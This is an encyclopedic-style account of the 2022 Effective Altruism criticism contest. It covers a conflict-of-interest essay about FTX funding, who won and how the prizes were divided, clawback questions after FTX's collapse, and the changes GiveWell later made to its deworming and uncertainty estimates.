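On 31 August, the day before the original deadline, someone writing as Sven Rone published *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*. Rone argued that relying on Sam Bankman-Fried's money gave EA a reason to adopt views that suited him. Rone's main example was 80,000 Hours, which had covered Bankman-Fried very favourably while EA benefited from his donations. It mentioned the donations as something to admire, but never as a possible source of bias.

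Rone thought that EA's reputation depended on Bankman-Fried's, which gave its members a reason beyond money to defend him from outsiders and play down criticism from colleagues, perhaps without noticing. If he were ever involved in an ethical or legal scandal, "the EA ecosystem would inevitably be damaged as well". EA's main protections were its internal forums and its invitations to criticise, which Rone considered far too weak. Rone wanted EA to identify and publicise its conflicts of interest, then work out how to reduce them.

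The essay did not win a prize, but one judge recommended it, after some hesitation, in the comments under the results. The judge did not accept all of its claims but thought that dependence on a few donors was an important risk, and plausibly relevant beyond Bankman-Fried and crypto.

After FTX went bankrupt in November, van Zuylen-Wood (2022), in *Is Effective Altruism Now Defective?*, described an EA organiser in New York considering whether Bankman-Fried's downfall was about to seriously damage the movement's finances and reputation. Rone had described this danger.

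A reader who had spent a long time looking for Rone's essay after the collapse pointed out that Rone had not predicted the fraud. The essay was about what Bankman-Fried's money might do to EA's judgement, and its argument would have applied just as well to an honest billionaire. Another reader came closer to the problem in a comment under the results, apparently written before the collapse, asking why EA showed so little curiosity about where the fortune came from, and whether any of it was from fees on scams or money laundering in the crypto markets.

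It would be unfair to blame the judges for not foreseeing a fraud that the essay did not foresee either. There were also reasonable objections to the essay's argument. When somebody later shared it on the Forum, one commenter replied that almost any source of money creates a conflict of interest, including government grants. The commenter added that a charity that depends on many small donors has a reason to do whatever looks good to them.

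But the panel was poorly placed to judge this entry, because the prize money came from the fortune Rone was warning about. Recusal couldn't solve this, since it deals with one judge's ties and the conflict affected the whole contest. Nothing suggests that the judges marked the essay down to protect their funder. Rone did admit having an incentive not to antagonise the judges, and trying to resist it.

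### Who won and who lost

In *How Democratic Is Effective Altruism* (2025), Bob Jacobs, who used to be closely involved in EA, wrote that the contest looks at first like strong evidence that EA rewards its critics, but that the winners and losers complicate this picture. He also quoted Carla Zoe Cremer, a former insider who had proposed reforms such as whistleblower protection and less reliance on billionaires. She complained that people in EA had congratulated themselves on running an essay competition while adopting none of her suggestions.

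A commenter in the Forum discussion of *How Democratic Is Effective Altruism* read the summaries of the 31 winners and counted only four as criticism of EA itself: the essays by Tyler Alterman, Michael Nielsen, Abraham Rowe and a user called Helen. Two of these won $5,000 each and two won $1,000 each, for a total of $12,000, a tenth of the prize money.

The commenter counted an essay only if a sceptical outsider might write it, or if it might make a member think less of EA or consider leaving. This strict definition excludes Gloor's alternative approach to population ethics, Richard Pettigrew's argument that taking risk aversion into account changes the case for longtermism, and Jan Kulveit's list of ways money can make things worse. Including these would bring the total to at least seven.

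Neither total can show that the judges were biased unless we know what share of all the entries criticised EA itself. Four winners out of 31 is what one would expect from a neutral panel if the share was about 13 per cent, but at 40 per cent one would expect about 12, and the shortfall would need explaining. Somebody could still estimate the share from the roughly 236 entries that did not come through the form, most of which were public Forum posts.

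Even that would miss the people who never entered. One of them later commented under the results that they had wanted to write a fundamental critique in 2022 but had found the task overwhelming. They had also doubted that it would be welcome, citing Mowshowitz's essay.

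## What the prizes were and how they were paid

As of June 2022, the contest offered prizes of $20,000, $5,000 and $1,000. Lizka and colleagues had set aside $100,000 and planned to award all of it, but had not fixed the number of prizes at each level. They said they might spend more if enough entries were good.

The organisers offered a possible extra prize of $100,000, as much as the rest of the prize pool, for outstanding work that looked likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment" in EA. Nobody won it, and the organisers did not mention it when they announced the results.

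### Bounties and advances

The referral bounty was 5 per cent of the prize, which came to $1,000 for a $20,000 winner, $250 for a $5,000 winner and $50 for an honourable mention. The organisers promised to contact referrers along with the winners but did not publish a list of referrers.

People could ask for advance funding, but the organisers did not guarantee it and would deduct any advance from a later prize. An entrant who received a $3,000 advance and then won $5,000 would get $2,000 more. Someone who won $1,000 after the same advance would presumably get nothing further, and the rules did not cover repaying the difference.

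An advance therefore added nothing to a large prize, but it protected an entrant who won little or nothing. This could matter a lot for a long project, because the contest paid out an average of only about $350 per submission. The deduction applied only to money from the organisers, so an entrant with a grant from somebody else could keep both the grant and any prize.

### How the money was divided

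The organisers ended up awarding $120,000:

$65,000 in top prizes + 7 × $5,000 + 20 × $1,000 = $120,000

The top and second prizes came to exactly $100,000, so the excess is the amount paid for honourable mentions. The total of 31 winning entries counts Alex Bates's two posts separately, although they shared one award.

| Prize | Winner | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | Alex Bates (two posts) | How GiveWell estimates what charities achieve, and how EA should handle uncertainty in such estimates |
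| $20,000 | Jennifer Lin | Whether comparisons with biology can forecast transformative AI |
| $20,000 | Lukas Gloor | Population ethics without an objective ranking of outcomes |
| $5,000 | Haydn Belfield | How well-meaning people can wrongly convince themselves that they are in an arms race, with a warning for AI |
| $5,000 | Toby Crisford | Whether estimates of catastrophic risk need correcting for the fact that we survived to make them |
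| $5,000 | eaanonymous1234 | How Animal Charity Evaluators assesses charities and explains its recommendations |
| $5,000 | AnonymousEAForumAccount | Understaffing, missing evaluations and poor communication in CEA's projects |
| $5,000 | Nuño Sempere | Whether Open Philanthropy's $200 million for criminal justice reform did less good than its global health grants |
| $5,000 | Tyler Alterman | The harm of valuing everything in life only as a means to doing good |
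| $5,000 | Michael Nielsen | EA as a whole, including its habit of treating any good criticism as a contribution to EA |

Bates received $25,000 for two overlapping posts, made up of a $20,000 top prize and a $5,000 second prize. One post rebuilt and criticised GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model, and the other drew general lessons about uncertainty from the same work. The judges thought each post was very valuable alone, but that the pair was worth less than twice as much as one, so they did not award two top prizes.

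Sempere also won $1,000 for the private submission. The judges accepted that keeping it private would lead to a better outcome. They encouraged him to report within 12 months how the organisation had dealt with the criticism, and to publish the original if it had not dealt with the main claims by then. Neither was a condition of the prize, and no good source shows whether he did either.

The Forum team also paid a $1,000 prize from its own budget, on top of the $120,000, for a comment that nobody had entered in the contest. The comment replied to David Thorstad's essay on existential risk, which won an honourable mention. The judges thought the comment supplied the counterarguments that the essay lacked.

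### How much went to AI, longtermism and cause prioritisation

Nine of the 31 winners were mainly about one of these subjects, and they received $40,000, a third of the money. This count puts each entry in at most one category, based on the organisers' summary of its main question.

- Two were about AI risk: Lin's and Belfield's. They won $25,000.
- Four were about longtermism or existential risk in general: Crisford's, Thorstad's, Richard Pettigrew's on risk aversion, and Eli Lifland's on whether the case for reducing existential risk depends on caring about future people. They won $8,000.
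- Three were about cause prioritisation: Sempere's public entry, Michael Plant's review of how Open Philanthropy chooses between causes, and Corentin Biteau's argument that EA may have overlooked a coming decline in energy supplies. They won $7,000.

The boundaries between categories are debatable, especially for longtermism. Population ethics affects how much future people count, so one could also count Gloor's essay and Magnus Vinding's critique of William MacAskill's views on creating happy people as longtermist, which would raise that category's total to six entries and $29,000. Sempere's private entry can't be classified.

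On the narrower count, entries about longtermism did rather badly, even though it was the area that had worried the organisers most. Four winning entries were about GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates, and they won $27,000. GiveWell publishes its spreadsheets, so an outsider can find a questionable number and work out how much it changes the estimate, while a critic of longtermism has much less to check.

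### What happened to the money when FTX failed

The organisers told winners to get in touch if they had not heard about claiming their prizes by 8 October 2022. FTX went bankrupt about a month later, so there was time to pay everyone first. But no good source shows when the money arrived, or whether every winner had received it before the bankruptcy.

It is also unclear whether anyone had to return prize money. The people winding up a bankrupt company can sometimes reclaim payments it made before it failed, which is called a clawback. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who wrote the winning essay on vegan nutrition, explained in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* that clawbacks are easy for payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy and possible for those made up to two years before.

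Some recipients of FTX grants did face demands for repayment. In the Manifold prediction market *Conditional on having received grant money (after Aug 11, 2022)*, users bet on whether at least one recipient of late grants would be asked to repay them as a result of the bankruptcy process. The market resolved to yes, but this is weak evidence and does not concern the contest.

The risk of clawback would have depended on who held the prize money. The winners were announced in October, so a payment directly from a bankrupt FTX company would have fallen well within the 90 days before the bankruptcy, when clawback is easier. But Lizka and colleagues wrote on 1 June that they already had the $100,000 set aside. If CEA or somebody else held the cash by then, FTX had paid it before the 90-day period, although the two-year period still applied. "Set aside" may also have meant only that the Future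 Fund had promised the money.

Van Nostrand decided to give up some FTX money, but it came from two separate grants worth $33,000. About a fifth was unspent when FTX failed, and Van Nostrand concluded that this part belonged to the victims. The legal deadline for reclaiming it passed in November 2024. Van Nostrand then emailed the FTX estate for months without an answer, and planned to donate the money to Feeding America, a food charity, if the estate still did not reply. Van Nostrand did not discuss the contest, but the same reasoning would seem to let winners keep a prize for a finished essay, because it lets people keep what they had already earned.

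It is also unclear whether FTX's failure ended plans for a second contest. Only Noah Birnbaum, in *Prizes for EA red teaming*, says directly that it did, without giving a source. The organisers do not seem to have announced a repeat, so there may have been no plan to cancel. A second contest could also have gone ahead without FTX's money. The Future Fund had offered up to $1.5 million in a separate competition for arguments about AI, and after FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy announced its own AI worldviews contest for 2023.

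### Changes at GiveWell

The best-documented change after a winning entry concerns deworming (giving children drugs that kill parasitic worms). GiveWell based its estimate of the benefits mainly on a randomised trial in Kenya, whose researchers surveyed the participants' incomes about 10, 15 and 20 years later. GiveWell averaged the three results, reduced the average by 87 per cent because it looked implausibly high, and assumed the remaining benefit would stay constant for 40 years.

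McGuire, Dupret and Plant, of the Happier Lives Institute, noticed that the measured benefit of deworming got smaller over time. Allowing for this decline reduced the total economic benefit by 60 per cent, according to the institute's *Four prize-winning posts from 2022*. Nearly all the deworming charities that GiveWell recommended would then have fallen below its funding bar of ten times the value of giving people cash.

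Alex Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, agreed that GiveWell had neglected the problem but thought the critics had exaggerated it. They had assumed that the benefit started at the average of the three surveys and declined from there, but a declining benefit must have started above the average. Starting from the first survey's result would have doubled their initial value. Cohen also thought the decline might be due to chance, since all the estimates were imprecise.

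Cohen initially expected to lower the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming by 10 to 30 per cent. If GiveWell had made that correction in 2019, it would have recommended $2–8 million less for deworming over the following years, out of $55 million, leaving that money for other programmes. In February 2023 McGuire added a note to the critique, calling Cohen's starting value reasonable and accepting the smaller reduction.

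The final figure was 10 per cent. Cohen, in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, compared two ways to read the surveys. If they are three rough measurements of one constant effect, the benefit over 40 years is worth 0.115 in the model's units. If they show a real decline, it is worth 0.093. Cohen gave each interpretation a 50 per cent weight:

0.5 × 0.115 + 0.5 × 0.093 = 0.104

This is about 10 per cent less than 0.115. Even complete confidence in the decline would have reduced the estimate by only 19 per cent, less than a third of the reduction the critics first calculated. One reason is that Cohen started by assuming a constant effect, after a quick review of ten other long-term studies found three with declining effects, two with increasing effects and five with mixed results. Cohen called the 50 per cent weight highly subjective and said a better review might lead to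 a different answer.

The critique clearly changed GiveWell's model, but its effect on later grants is less certain. GiveWell could not yet say how the adjustment would affect its deworming funding. It had already removed four deworming programmes from its list of top charities in August 2022, but Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* attributed this to new criteria requiring a high likelihood of significant impact. The contest also deserves little credit for the critique, which was part of the Happier Lives Institute's own work on deworming.

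GiveWell also changed its plans for dealing with uncertainty, the main subject of Bates's posts. It first replied to Bates that it thought each supposed error was either not an error or not worth fixing, because fixing it would not change any grants. But in December 2023, GiveWell announced in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it would routinely give a range as well as a best guess for the most important numbers in its models.

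For some programmes, GiveWell would also run simple simulations, which recalculate the result many times with different plausible inputs. In its example, the best guess was that a project to distribute mosquito nets in Uganda did 18 times as much good as handing out cash, with a range from 7 to 27 times. GiveWell thanked Bates, Sam Nolan and others; Nolan's winning entry was a similar analysis. GiveWell would still rank programmes by its best guesses and did not expect its grants to change much.

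Bates, Nolan and the deworming researchers also received money from GiveWell. In September 2022, GiveWell launched the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of its own cost-effectiveness estimates. It announced in December that Bates's review of its model had won $5,000. It also granted $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute because the deworming critique had influenced its thinking and helped to inspire the contest.

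The EA contest had awarded very different amounts for the same work, giving Bates $25,000 and the deworming researchers $1,000. GiveWell's $20,000 was partly a reward for inspiring its competition, so the amounts are not strictly comparable. Still, $1,000 looks too low for a contest meant to change what EA does, since the EA judges knew about Cohen's $2–8 million estimate when they chose the winners, and they called GiveWell's response a strong positive sign.

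### Changes elsewhere

Documented changes at the other organisations that winning entries criticised are harder to find. Lizka and colleagues hoped to meet winners to discuss how to turn their work into concrete changes, but it is unclear whether these meetings took place. Gavin Leech announced an "EA Bug Tracker" in *What I learned from the criticism contest* to keep valid criticisms from being forgotten, but no good source shows what became of it.

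Two weeks before the results, AnonymousEAForumAccount, who later won a prize, wrote under the launch post that the largest EA organisations should report whether the contest had changed their views, and that authors should say whether anyone had addressed their concerns. Otherwise, the commenter warned, the contest might look in hindsight like "kabuki theater". The organisers do not appear to have published such a review.
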